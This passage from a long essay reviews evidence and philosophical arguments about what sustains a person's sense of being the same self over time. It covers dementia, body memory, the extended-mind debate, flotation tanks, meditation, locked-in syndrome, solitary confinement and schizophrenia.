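The two kinds of report conflict less than they seem to, because feeling cut off from the recent past is different from believing that one has become someone else. The woman in Toulouse felt cut off from the preceding minutes or days, but she still described the person she had not heard from as herself. Other famous patients could also think beyond the present. H.M., who lost his memory after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, worried about what he might have done and how his actions would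 affect the future. K.C. could not imagine future events, but he could reason about the long-term consequences of his decisions. Memory for recent events may be necessary for experience to feel continuous, but not for believing that one is the same person. To test this, researchers would have to ask patients like those in Toulouse the question that Clare and colleagues asked.

### What the body remembers

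In the eighteenth century, Joseph Butler and Thomas Reid pointed out another problem with Locke's view. To recognise a memory as her own, a person must already be familiar with herself, so that familiarity can't come from memory. In *Self across time* (2016), Thomas Fuchs argues that it comes from the living body. A traveller who wakes in a hotel may need a moment to remember which city she is in, but she doesn't have to work out who she is.

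Everyone has a heartbeat, so this bodily feeling could seem too general to explain why someone feels like the particular person she is. Fuchs's answer is body memory, the habits, skills and postures that a person acquires over her life and uses without recalling how she learned them. A practised typist may be unable to say where the letters are on the keyboard. Fuchs quotes the philosopher Gaston Bachelard, who wrote that people returning to their childhood home after 20 years would not stumble on its one high step. Painful experience can also shape these habits. The writer Aharon Appelfeld survived the Second World War as a child refugee in the Ukrainian forests. He later forgot many names and dates, but for years afterwards he walked fast and close to the walls.

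Fuchs describes a patient of his own, a 78-year-old man with advanced dementia who could hardly move about on his own and mostly failed to recognise his relatives. One day, when his grandchildren were playing football outside, he got up and joined them. For half an hour he dribbled, showed them tricks and explained how to do them. Fuchs concludes that the man's self reached further back than his conscious memory.

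The case shows that part of his past still shaped what he did, but not that he felt like the boy who had once played for a club. He could have dribbled just as well without that feeling. The term "body memory" can also mislead, because these skills depend on the brain too. They often survive damage to the hippocampus because they rely largely on other brain circuits. Fuchs would reply that the skills also fit a particular body, so someone whose brain was transplanted into another body would have to relearn how to run and play the piano. That is plausible, but someone who places the self in the brain could agree and say that the brain had lost the body it had learned to control.

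Most other evidence for body memory comes from interviews and single cases. Davis and colleagues describe a woman who no longer felt at home in her body after heart surgery left a scar on her chest. She regained her sense of continuity by touching the scar and making sense of what had happened. Many stroke survivors feel like the same person despite large physical changes. Among people with electrodes implanted in their brains, some feel restored and others feel less like themselves. So changes to the body don't always disturb a person's sense of continuity, and people can often adjust to them.

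A better test would be to study people who are losing their habits and skills. In Clare and colleagues' survey, 30 per cent of people with Parkinson's disease dementia and 33 per cent of people with Lewy body dementia reported discontinuity, compared with 20 per cent of people with Alzheimer's disease. The difference might reflect lost habits and skills, since the first two conditions often impair movement. But only 92 people in the sample had either of these conditions, the differences between diagnoses were not statistically reliable overall, and both conditions have other effects, such as hallucinations, that could make people feel unlike themselves.

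### Disruption, nostalgia and life stories

There is more empirical evidence linking a stable course of life to a sense of continuity. Davis and colleagues found many studies in which people felt less continuous after a diagnosis, a separation, a change of occupation or a move to another country. Some described feeling derailed, as if their lives had left the expected track. These studies show that disruption can weaken the sense of continuity, but they are less direct evidence that an undisturbed life produces it, because people whose lives are going as expected may have no reason to think about whether they feel continuous.

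Davis and colleagues suspect that the six sources back one another up, so a person would lose all sense of continuity only if all six failed. If each source failed independently in one person in five, all six would fail together in only about six people in 100,000. But the sources are not independent, because someone who emigrates may lose her home, her routines and the company of old friends in the same week. Continuity is probably also a matter of degree, so a person could feel noticeably less like herself after losing only two or three sources.

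Nostalgia may help people recover a sense of continuity. Most studies, across many cultures, find that it is linked to a stronger sense of continuity. Areni, Momeni and Reynolds, for example, concluded in 2022 that watching old television commercials on YouTube can re-establish this sense. Nostalgia may work by reviving what it felt like to be one's earlier self, without requiring a detailed memory of any event. But it also tends to make people feel connected to others, and some researchers think this connection explains the stronger sense of continuity.

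Telling a life story seems to help mainly when something has gone wrong, which suggests that it is more a way of repairing self-continuity than its usual foundation. Habermas and Köber found that healthy adults who connected the events of their lives more with their own development also felt more familiar with their past selves, but only if they had been through a serious disruption in the previous four years. According to *The Seven Selves of Dementia*, people with mild Alzheimer's disease also think about their life stories to maintain continuity, and they draw on their memories more than healthy people do when they worry about losing it. Being able to explain this continuity may be more important for the young. Chandler and colleagues linked suicidal tendencies in adolescents to difficulty explaining why they remained the same person, whereas Tippett's patients were often sure that they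 were the same person but gave hardly any explanation.

Older adults generally report a stronger sense of continuity than younger ones, although their memory for events is weaker. Time seems to pass faster for them, which may make the past feel closer. They have also had more years to repeat their habits and more practice at coping with change. Nobody has separated these explanations. Davis and colleagues suggest that slow brain activity also links moments, but it hasn't been shown to do so over years.

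### Belongings and other people

Many of these supports depend on things outside a person's body. The habit of climbing a particular staircase depends on that staircase, and nostalgia often depends on a reminder such as a song or a sister. Davis and colleagues cite research on hoarding by Skirrow and colleagues, who reported that people with Asperger syndrome used their collections to make up for weak memories of their own past. This raises the question of whether such things only help to steady the self or are part of it.

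Clark and Chalmers thought belongings could be part of the self. They count the address in Otto's notebook as one of his beliefs, and they point out that most people regard their beliefs as part of who they are, including those they aren't thinking about. If some of Otto's beliefs are in the notebook, some of Otto is too. They argue that the only way to avoid this conclusion is to reduce the self to whatever a person is conscious of right now, which leaves very little that could last.

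In *Varieties of the extended self*, Heersmink (2020) makes a similar argument about the narrative self. A person's life story consists of memories of her own past, and she can recall some of these only with the help of other people or objects such as photographs and souvenirs. He concludes that the narrative self is sometimes spread across a person and her surroundings. In one of his examples, researchers asked a couple to name a show they had seen on their honeymoon more than 40 years earlier. Neither could name it when asked separately. When they were together, the wife remembered that John Hanson had been in it, which helped the husband remember the title, *Desert Song*.

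Adams and Aizawa would probably object that the title was in the husband's brain all along and that his wife's remark only helped him recall it. The example shows that two people can remember more together than apart, but a cue can be necessary for remembering something without being part of the memory. Heersmink needs the stronger claim that the couple form a single memory system. He does not extend the minimal self across the couple, so on his view the wife and husband still have separate experiences.

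The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker raised a different objection, which is close to the question raised in 2013. If a self includes whatever a person is using, it becomes a different combination every time she puts down a notebook and picks up a photo album, and nothing lasting is left. Heersmink answers that belongings and partners are often more durable than the brain's own memories. A wedding photograph looks much the same after 40 years, while the bride's memory of the day has faded or changed. Parents and spouses often stay for decades and keep reminding a person of what she has done. This reply works well for a family home but less well for things people replace every few years.

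### Could the mind extend without the self?

Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, argues that a notebook could never become part of Otto, even if the two formed a larger thinking system. Before Otto starts using the notebook, there is only a biological man. Afterwards, there is also a hybrid of man and notebook. The man still exists as a distinct individual, because he still has a poor memory and has to look things up. Both the man and the hybrid are therefore continuous with the earlier Otto. But two different individuals can't both be identical to one earlier individual, a rule philosophers adopted because of cases such as surgeons putting the two halves of a brain into different bodies. Harris concludes that the hybrid is not Otto, and that no self ever extends, because every supposed extension leaves a biological person in place.

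However, the argument seems to rule out ordinary growth. When a tree grows a new branch, the rest of the tree remains and is continuous with the earlier tree. By the same reasoning, the tree with the branch would be a new individual, and the original tree could never gain a branch. Harris has to explain why the man without his notebook counts as a second individual when the tree without its branch does not. He could say that the man is a complete person who would survive the loss of the notebook, but the tree would also survive the loss of its branch.

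Harris also considers the suggestion that Otto is whichever candidate most resembles his earlier self. A defender of the extended self could pick the hybrid, because it preserves more of what Otto used to know. Harris replies that the biological man still has a failing memory, as the earlier Otto did. Which candidate is the closer match depends on whether what a person remembers matters more than how well he remembers it, and the Otto story doesn't settle that.

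Neisser (2024), in *Visceral Extension and the Beast-Machine*, looks for a boundary of the self that includes some devices but excludes notebooks. He starts from Anil Seth's proposal that the feeling of being a self comes from the predictions the brain uses to keep the body's internal state within safe limits. On this view, a device becomes part of the self only if the brain includes it in this regulation. A device that the brain used to control the heart might qualify. Otto's notebook has no such connection, so it isn't part of his self even though it extends his thinking.

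Neisser admits that his criterion may be too strict and considers including devices whose position a person can feel, as she can with her own limbs. Heersmink describes an artificial leg of this kind. Surgeons connected pairs of muscles in the remaining part of Jim Ewing's leg so that he could control the artificial leg and feel its position. Ewing said that the robot "became part of me". This wider boundary fits his report well, as well as the intuition that losing a leg is different from losing a notebook. But it relies on the idea that interoception grounds the self, for which there is still little evidence. It also concerns the bodily self, whereas Heersmink is discussing a life story, so Neisser and Heersmink could both be right.

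### A lost notebook and a new home

If Otto leaves his notebook on a bus, then by Clark and Chalmers's reasoning he has lost many of his beliefs and with them part of himself. Heersmink's argument implies that the effect on his self depends on what the notebook contained. Losing addresses would hardly affect his narrative self, because they are not memories of his life, but losing a diary could remove whole years from his life story. Harris and Neisser would both say that although Otto can no longer find the museum, he himself is intact.

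Otto's feelings would not settle the matter. William James observed that losing possessions brings "a sense of the shrinkage of our personality" as well as inconvenience. Heersmink cites a 2015 study by Clayton, Leshner and Almond in which people separated from their smartphones reported some anxiety and loss of identity. But people can also feel diminished when they lose a job or a reputation, which are hardly parts of a memory system. Otto would probably be frightened and helpless, and would still feel that this was happening to *him*.

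Moving into a care home would be a harder test for, say, a woman with dementia who has lived in the same house for 40 years. At home, she can make tea by habit, without having to recall where the kettle is. The photographs in the hall help her with her grandchildren's names, and a neighbour asks about the job she used to have. In the care home, she would have to learn where everything is, and her illness has damaged her ability to learn more than anything else. She may still have all the habits she had a week earlier, but they would no longer work in her new surroundings. Fuchs accepts this dependence on places and people when he writes that people with dementia can go on being themselves if they live in a suitable place among suitable people.

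For Heersmink, the move could remove part of her narrative self. Harris denies that it dismantles her self, but says it may be just as serious, because people can have good reason to care about the larger system they belong to. Neisser's boundary goes with her, since her heart and lungs work as before, so this account is the least helpful here. It may explain why she still feels that she is someone, but not why she might feel less like the person she was.

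Researchers could study such moves by asking people Clare and colleagues' question before and after they move, and by comparing those who take their furniture and photographs with those who can't. They would have to account for illness, because people often move when their dementia gets worse. If familiar belongings preserved the feeling of continuity, this would show that surroundings help keep the self stable. It would not show that belongings are part of a person, but explaining stability doesn't require that.

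The woman and her house are slowly coupled, because she has arranged its rooms over the years and the rooms guide what she does every day. The house changes so little that it brings her back to the same routines after an upsetting visit or a bad night. A long marriage can work similarly, although a husband also changes and has views of his own. The question of 2013 treats constant interaction as something the self has to withstand, which is reasonable when company and mood change by the hour. But a person can also become steadier through coupling with things that change more slowly than she does.

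This kind of stability has drawbacks. The simulated robots that had adapted to a partner did badly when that partner disappeared, and the woman's reliance on her house makes leaving it very hard. Surroundings that stay the same can also preserve a self that a person would rather leave behind, as many adults notice when they spend a week with their parents and start behaving like teenagers.

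## Isolation, paralysis and schizophrenia as tests

A woman who moves into a care home loses her familiar surroundings, but she can still see, move about and talk to people. Experiments, illness and imprisonment can cut people off from the world and other people much more thoroughly. These cases can test the explanations of a stable self because the explanations predict different results for them.

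If the brain's own activity sustains the self, a person should feel much the same when her exchange with the world stops. If coupling with the world sustains it, isolation should weaken it, and losing more kinds of coupling should weaken it further. If the self depends on periodic decoupling, short isolation should do no harm and might even help, but long isolation should be harmful because it gives her nothing to return to. Constant absorption in the world should also be harmful, because it never lets her withdraw.

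No waking person loses every kind of interaction, so each result depends on which kinds remain. It also depends on which aspect of the self researchers ask about, since a person may lose track of where her body ends and still have no doubt about who she is.

### An hour in a flotation tank

In a flotation tank, a person lies in the dark on water salty enough to keep her afloat. Hruby, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Induction of altered states of consciousness during Floatation-REST*, tested 50 healthy adults in a tank that held 1,100 litres of water and 550 kilograms of Epsom salt. The water was at skin temperature, about 35°C, and participants wore earplugs. Each person spent an hour in the tank and an hour on a waterbed in another dark, quiet room, in random order and typically a week apart. Everyone had already tried both for half an hour, to reduce the effect of novelty.

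After each session, participants chose one of seven drawings of a body, with outlines ranging from faint to strong, to show how clearly they had felt their own boundaries. They also rated how far they had lost their sense of time and estimated how long the hour had felt. They completed an anxiety questionnaire before and after each session. The table gives the median answers.

| Measure | Tank | Waterbed |
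|---|---|---|
| Strength of body boundary (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Loss of the sense of time (0 to 100) | 70 | 58 |
| Estimated length of the hour, in minutes | 60 | 49 |
| Anxiety before and after (10 to 80) | 39, then 25 | 34, then 27 |

Many people thought the hour in the tank had been much shorter and many others thought it much longer, even though the estimate of 60 minutes looks accurate. People who lost more of their body boundary did not tend to lose more of their sense of time (a correlation of −0.07), so the tank seems to disturb the two separately. The researchers did not ask whether people felt like a different person, which is distinct from both effects.

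In both rooms, people lay alone and still in the dark. The tank mainly removed contrast at the skin, since water, air and body were all at nearly the same temperature and hardly anything pressed on the back. People apparently rely on current touch and temperature to feel where their bodies end, which supports the prediction from coupling, at least for the bodily boundary. However, participants were naked in the tank and clothed on the waterbed. Also, 70 per cent of them practised meditation, yoga or something similar at least monthly, which may have made them more likely to notice such changes.

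A flotation tank also leaves the brain's exchange with the rest of the body intact. According to *Taking the body off the mind*, floating makes people more aware of their breath and heartbeat. Floating therefore can't show whether the brain's own activity could maintain a self without the body.

### Dissolving the boundary on purpose

Some meditators can lose the same boundary without a tank. Nave, Trautwein and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Boundary Dissolution in Meditation*, gave 46 experienced meditators three weeks of special training. The meditators then lay in a brain scanner and alternated, a minute at a time, between keeping a clear sense of their boundaries and dissolving it. The researchers then interviewed each meditator for about half an hour, and two raters classified each account.

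To keep their boundaries clear, most participants moved their attention around the body from one sensation to the next. To dissolve their boundaries, 29 of the 46 relaxed and let go of effort, a technique that was associated with the deepest dissolution. Twelve people lost most or all sense of being in a particular place, and one of them described melting together with the bed, like a puddle. But 23 still experienced themselves as an observer in the ordinary way, and only seven completely lost the division between observer and observed.

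Participants lay still in the same scanner throughout, so the main change was in how they used their attention. Nave and colleagues think the result supports the enactive view that a bounded self depends on activity, because people weakened it by letting go of activity. Someone who places the self in the brain could reply that attention is itself brain activity, but would then face the difficulty that brain activity could dissolve the boundary as well as maintain it.

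The participants also knew what the researchers hoped to find. A meditation teacher who co-wrote the paper had trained them to dissolve their boundaries, and this may have shaped what they experienced and how they described it. It is unclear whether such moments affect the feeling of being the same person over time. Davis and colleagues found two studies in which meditation affected this feeling, and a third in which the feeling was unrelated to how mindful people generally were.

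### Why dissolution can be pleasant and brief

Of the 46 meditators, 29 found losing the boundary of their body pleasant and seven found it unpleasant. Fourteen disliked keeping their boundaries clear, which some experienced as constraining.

Floating also reduced anxiety more than lying on the waterbed did, by an average of 11.7 points compared with 7.9. Once Hruby and colleagues took body boundaries into account, the difference shrank from about 3.7 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically reliable. They conclude that floating reduces anxiety by dissolving the body boundary. But participants reported both their anxiety and their sense of the boundary after the session, so relaxing more may instead have caused the boundary to dissolve.

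For *The micro-phenomenology of Floatation-REST*, Hruby, Wittmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people straight after floating in a tank. At first, participants felt their bodies clearly. Then, in varying order, most lost track of their position in the tank, felt their bodies blur into the water, and let go, which often meant trusting the water to carry them. In the deepest phase, many felt safe and only two mentioned slight anxiety. Their sense of time, place and body returned either suddenly or when a light and a gong ended the session.

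A floater can switch on the light or press an alarm, and she knows that the hour will end. The four meditators who reacted most negatively felt afraid because they were losing control. Whether dissolution is pleasant probably depends a good deal on feeling able to stop it, but none of these researchers deliberately varied that control. People who dislike such experiences are also less likely to volunteer. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers excluded one woman who had left the light on because the dark made her uncomfortable.

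It is easier to explain why the experience is brief. An hour in an isolation tank barely changes a person's memories, habits and neural connections. The signals she uses to sense where her body ends return as soon as she moves or touches the side. We would expect this if current sensation maintains the bodily boundary while something that changes more slowly maintains her sense of being the same person.

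### Paralysis with sensation intact

Locked-in syndrome leaves people almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. It often follows a stroke in the brainstem and can last for decades. Hordila, García‐Bravo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Locked‐in syndrome* that patients remain conscious and can think, hear and breathe, and that they can usually blink and move their eyes up and down. They still feel their bodies, to varying degrees.

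In *From armchair to wheelchair*, Nizzi, Demertzi and colleagues (2012) sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome. Patients blinked to respond to 15 statements about their identity, their bodies and the meaning of their lives. Each answer scored from −2 (a complete break with their earlier self) to +2 (full continuity). The 44 patients who answered every question had an average total score of +3. Twenty healthy medical professionals, who answered as if they were locked in, averaged −1. On the statements about identity, most patients reported feeling like the same person as before.

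An average of +3 is only slightly positive on a scale from −30 to +30, and the patients' scores varied widely. Of the three groups of statements, only those about the meaning of life clearly separated patients from professionals. Patients who accepted their changed bodies tended to feel more continuous (a correlation of 0.31), so their bodies still mattered to their sense of who they were.

Only 53 of the 168 people returned the questionnaire, and those who felt worst may have been the least likely to reply. A carer also had to help each patient respond. Some patients may also have come to judge themselves by different standards. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* calls this a "response shift", in which people reconsider what they value after a serious illness. A patient who used to think of herself as an athlete may now think of herself as a mother,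 and so sincerely say she has not changed.

Even with these doubts, the answers are evidence against the idea that people must move around in the world to keep feeling like themselves. Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015), in *Locked-in syndrome*, accept that the condition challenges embodied theories, especially those that explain the mind through sensorimotor skill. Defenders of such theories may have to say that the body mattered only while the patient was acquiring her skills. Kyselo and Di Paolo reply that enactive theorists never equated embodiment with movement, and that a paralysed body still maintains itself and keeps some forms of agency. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because every living patient has a body that maintains itself.

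Most patients also keep some social contact. van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues (2026), in *What is It Like to Communicate While Locked-In?*, interviewed eight people who were or had been locked in, eight partners and children of such people, and ten health professionals. The patients communicated with letter boards, eye trackers and whatever small movements they had left. One couple formed an O with their mouths to say "I love you". But typing a sentence can take minutes, so patients often missed their turn in a group conversation or the moment for a joke. All eight had heard others talk about them in their presence. One said that a person who couldn't communicate might as well be "a statue in the corner". All eight could also describe people who had made them feel seen as a person.

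Van Balen and colleagues studied only whether patients are treated as people, which is different from whether they feel like the same person. Their interviews nevertheless show that these patients are not isolated minds. People with total locked-in syndrome, who cannot move even their eyes, would be a much stricter test. Three of the relatives interviewed had a partner or parent in this state. One daughter said it had become harder to see her mother as a person once all communication had stopped, but her mother had no way to say how she felt.

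### Losing the feeling of one's body

In 1971, when Ian Waterman was 19, an illness destroyed the nerve fibres that carried touch and the sense of position from below his neck. His muscles still worked, but he couldn't control them because he didn't know where his limbs were. He slowly taught himself to sit, stand and walk by watching his body and planning each movement, so he could fall over if the lights went out.

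Neurologist Jonathan Cole's accounts of the case mainly describe how Waterman regained control of his movements, but they also portray a man with a firm sense of who he is. However, Waterman had not lost all contact with his body. He could still feel pain and temperature, sensation in his head was normal, and his vagus nerve could still carry signals from his heart and other organs. He also used sight to replace the lost feedback from touch when he moved. His case suggests that one kind of coupling between movement and sensation can replace another, but it doesn't show that a stable sense of self needs no such coupling.

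Studies of larger groups suggest that losing bodily feedback somewhat disturbs the sense of self. *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2012) compared 30 people with spinal cord injuries with 16 healthy people. The injured group scored higher on a scale of depersonalisation, the feeling of being detached from oneself or one's body. This fits the idea that signals from the body support the self. But someone who can't feel her legs may truthfully say that they don't seem to belong to her, yet still be as sure as ever of who she is. A spinal injury also changes people's work, relationships and mood, any of which could make them feel detached.

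### Solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement can move and feel normally but spend most or all of the day alone in a cell. In 1983, the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described 14 such prisoners in Massachusetts, whose symptoms included hallucinations, panic, extreme sensitivity to noise and difficulty thinking. The psychologist Craig Haney, who studied prisoners at Pelican Bay in California, later described men who became unsure of who they were. Some provoked the guards to get a reaction and so prove to themselves that they still existed. These men seem to have lacked a response from another person, as we would expect if coupling sustains the self.

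These accounts don't establish that isolation caused the symptoms. Grassian's prisoners were suing the prison system over their conditions, which gave them a reason to emphasise the harm. Prisons also often isolate people who are already mentally ill. To account for existing illness, Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed Colorado prisoners with and without mental illness for a year, some in isolation and others not. The groups differed at the start, but all improved slightly, and the isolated prisoners did not deteriorate compared with the others. Critics pointed out that many prisoners had spent time in isolation before the first test, and that some in the comparison groups were isolated for part of the year. The study also measured psychiatric symptoms, not whether people still felt like themselves.

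Solitary confinement combines a lack of company with monotony, fear and powerlessness. A flotation tank removes company and nearly all stimulation, and people mostly enjoy it, so neither loss seems harmful when a person chooses it and it lasts an hour. Solitary confinement lasts longer and is imposed. To find out how much company matters, researchers could compare prisoners who are alone in their cells with prisoners who share equally small and monotonous cells for as many hours. If company sustains the self, those with cellmates should feel more continuous with their earlier selves. They might also feel less distinct from their cellmates, so the researchers would have to ask about both.

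### Schizophrenia and the line between self and other

In schizophrenia, contact with other people can threaten the self. In 2013, Froese and colleagues used schizophrenia as their example of how interaction can dissolve a person's identity, and Froese later wrote about the illness again with the philosopher Joel Krueger.

Many patients with schizophrenia feel cut off from themselves and from others. One said, "My I-feeling is diminished." Some experience their bodies as machines they have to operate, so even small talk or a simple gesture takes deliberate effort. But some also report that the boundary between themselves and other people feels too weak. In *Lost in the Socially Extended Mind*, Froese and Krueger try to explain how the same illness can have both effects.

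Psychiatrists have developed interview guides to record such experiences. The Examination of Anomalous Self-Experience has an item called "Confusion with the Other", for patients who feel mixed up with the person they are talking to and no longer know whose thoughts, feelings or expressions are whose. The later Examination of Anomalous World Experience has a section on self-other demarcation, with nine items:

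- being excessively attuned to other people
- having an unusual influence over them
- being pathologically open to them
- being controlled
- merging psychologically with someone, or having fluid boundaries
- merging with everyone
- being uncertain about one's own identity or attitudes
- being uncertain about one's physical boundaries
- being imitated

Froese and Krueger think these experiences exaggerate a real influence between people, though they look like hallucinations if the self is inside the head and separate from others. Conversation normally blends people's moods and movements to some extent, and most people don't notice because they feel firmly rooted in their own bodies. On Froese and Krueger's view, a person with a weakened sense of self is unusually sensitive to this blending, so the same amount of influence can feel like an invasion or a merger.

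This explanation works well for patients who feel merged with someone during a conversation, but less well for those who feel merged with everyone, since they can't be interacting with everyone. It also leaves much of the 2013 question unanswered, because if a strong sense of self keeps people from losing themselves in company, we still need to know what makes it strong. Froese and Krueger point to the body, but they also hold that people acquire a stable first-person perspective through social contact. They leave it to further research to explain how social contact produces the stability that protects people during that contact.

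There is independent evidence that schizophrenia disturbs the sense of self. Davis and colleagues cite several reviews and an empirical study that link psychotic symptoms with a weaker feeling of continuity. *Development of Embodied Sense of Self Scale (ESSS)* (Asai, Kanayama and colleagues, 2016) describes a 25-item questionnaire that distinguished 15 patients with schizophrenia from healthy people. Some items concern the boundary of the self, such as "Thoughts that come to mind seem to be someone else's," and others concern continuity, such as feeling completely different from one's past self. Among 718 students, those who scored high on items about ownership also tended to score high on items about memory and identity (the two factors correlated at 0.61). But the scale also asks about dropping things and bumping into people, and the patients were taking antipsychotic drugs, which can affect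 movement. They had also spent more than ten years in hospital on average.

Medication does not always restore the feeling of being oneself. *Relating movement markers of schizophrenia to self-experience* reports interviews with four medicated patients, all of whom said they felt insecure about being themselves or being a person.

### Protective withdrawal

Experiments have found that patients with schizophrenia synchronise their movements with others less than healthy people do, at least when their condition is stable. This is the opposite of what might be expected if patients get lost in contact with others. Most of those tested were taking medication.

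Froese and Krueger suggest that some patients hold back to protect themselves. They may avoid company, or keep talking while staying slightly out of step so that the other person's rhythm doesn't take over. This could explain why patients give fewer signals that invite a partner to continue, and why partners feel less rapport with patients who gesture more. Years of avoidance could also erode patients' social skills until they couldn't synchronise even if they wanted to. In Kyselo's terms, they would be protecting their distinction from others by sacrificing participation.

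Froese and Krueger also cite experiments in which patients synchronised normally with virtual characters or imitated people in videos as much as others did. They attribute this to the absence of another person to merge with. But in one of these experiments, the virtual character mimicked the patients' movements, so character and patient influenced each other and were coupled by the standard that Froese and colleagues used in 2013. The important factor for patients may therefore be whether they believe that another person is there.

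As it stands, the explanation is hard to refute because it can account for both unusually close synchrony, as a sign that a patient is lost in the interaction, and unusually loose synchrony, as a sign that she is protecting herself. Social anxiety and drugs that slow people down could also reduce synchrony. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to measure what patients feel as well as how they move.

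For example, patients could talk to someone over a video link that the researchers sometimes replaced with a recording, and rate every minute how merged they felt with the other person. If withdrawal is protective, patients should first feel merged, then synchronize less, and then feel less merged. Synchrony should also be lower with a live partner than with a recording, provided the patients can sense the difference. The researchers could then ask patients to move in time with their partner. Those who had been protecting themselves should manage it but find it disturbing, whereas those who had lost the skill should have trouble with the recording too. Froese and Krueger also suggest looking for abnormal synchrony in brain activity and physiology, which people can't easily hold back.

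Music and dance therapy may provide a gentler test, because patients practise moving in and out of coordination with others. Froese and Krueger report some evidence that improvising music with a therapist reduces symptoms, at least in the short term. If such sessions also reduced confusion between self and other, this would suggest that patients can learn to tolerate the blending of self and other that is normal in social contact. If close coordination made the confusion worse, withdrawal would seem a sensible way to avoid it.

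### Faulty prediction

Another explanation is that patients' brains are poor at predicting the results of the patients' own movements. This would help explain why some patients feel that someone else is controlling them. The fault should also be present when patients are alone, which fits the finding that their brains dull the feeling of their own touch less than other people's brains do. Froese and Krueger's account better explains why someone would feel merged with a friend during a conversation, since it is less obvious how faulty prediction would cause that.

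The two accounts can be combined. Suppose two people are carrying a table, and one of them works out her partner's contribution by subtracting the predicted effect of her own movements from what she feels. Let the partner's contribution have a variance of 1 and let her prediction errors have an independent variance *e*. The share of the remainder that really comes from her partner is then

1 / (1 + *e*).

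The share is 80 per cent if *e* is 0.25 but only 31 per cent if *e* is 2.25. In the second case, most of what she attributes to her partner comes from errors about her own movements. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how poor prediction could make it harder for her to tell her own movements from her partner's, even though the two influence each other no more than before. They would also give "a weakened sense of self" a more definite meaning than Froese and Krueger do.

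Researchers could test this by giving the same patients both the force-matching task and the video conversation. If faulty prediction makes people vulnerable to merging with others, the patients whose own touch feels least dulled should feel most merged with a live partner. If the two results are unrelated, feeling controlled and feeling merged probably have different causes.

### How the predictions fare

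| Case | What people kept | What it supports | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flotation | Heartbeat, breathing, memory, a way out | Coupling, for the bodily boundary | Clothing, temperature, experience of meditation |
| Meditation | Nearly all sensation | A boundary that depends on attention and effort | Training, expectations |
| Locked-in syndrome | Sensation, hearing, some communication | A self that survives the loss of most movement | Low response rate, help from carers, changed standards |
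| Loss of bodily feedback | Sight, company, signals from the organs | Coupling, weakly, with one kind able to replace another | Effects of injury on mood and daily life |
| Solitary confinement | Movement, sensation, a little contact | Coupling, weakly, and harm from long isolation | Fear, monotony, earlier illness |
| Schizophrenia | All forms of contact | A weak self that contact can overwhelm | Medication, anxiety, faulty prediction |

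Locked-in patients provide the best support for the prediction from endogenous activity, because most of them still felt like the same person. But they could also feel their bodies, hear their families and respond to them, so an enactive theorist can explain this equally well. None of these cases separated a conscious brain from its body.

An hour in a tank is pleasant, while months in solitary confinement are reported to be harmful. This fits the idea that short decoupling is harmless and long isolation is not, but the tank and the prison also differ in almost every other way. There is even less evidence about constant absorption, partly because sleep interrupts it in everyone. One patient with schizophrenia described life as "either complete automatism, or complete control", with periods of automatic activity that left no memory. That resembles absorption without recovery, but healthy people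 also do routine things, such as brushing their teeth, without remembering them.

A better experiment would keep volunteers in the same comfortable room for an hour, a day or a week, with or without a daily conversation. Researchers would repeatedly ask them how clearly they felt their boundaries and how connected they felt to any visitor. If periodic decoupling helps, their sense of self should stay as steady or become steadier in the first hours, and weaken only later. If the self needs nearly continuous contact, it should start to weaken much sooner, and one conversation a day should not prevent this.
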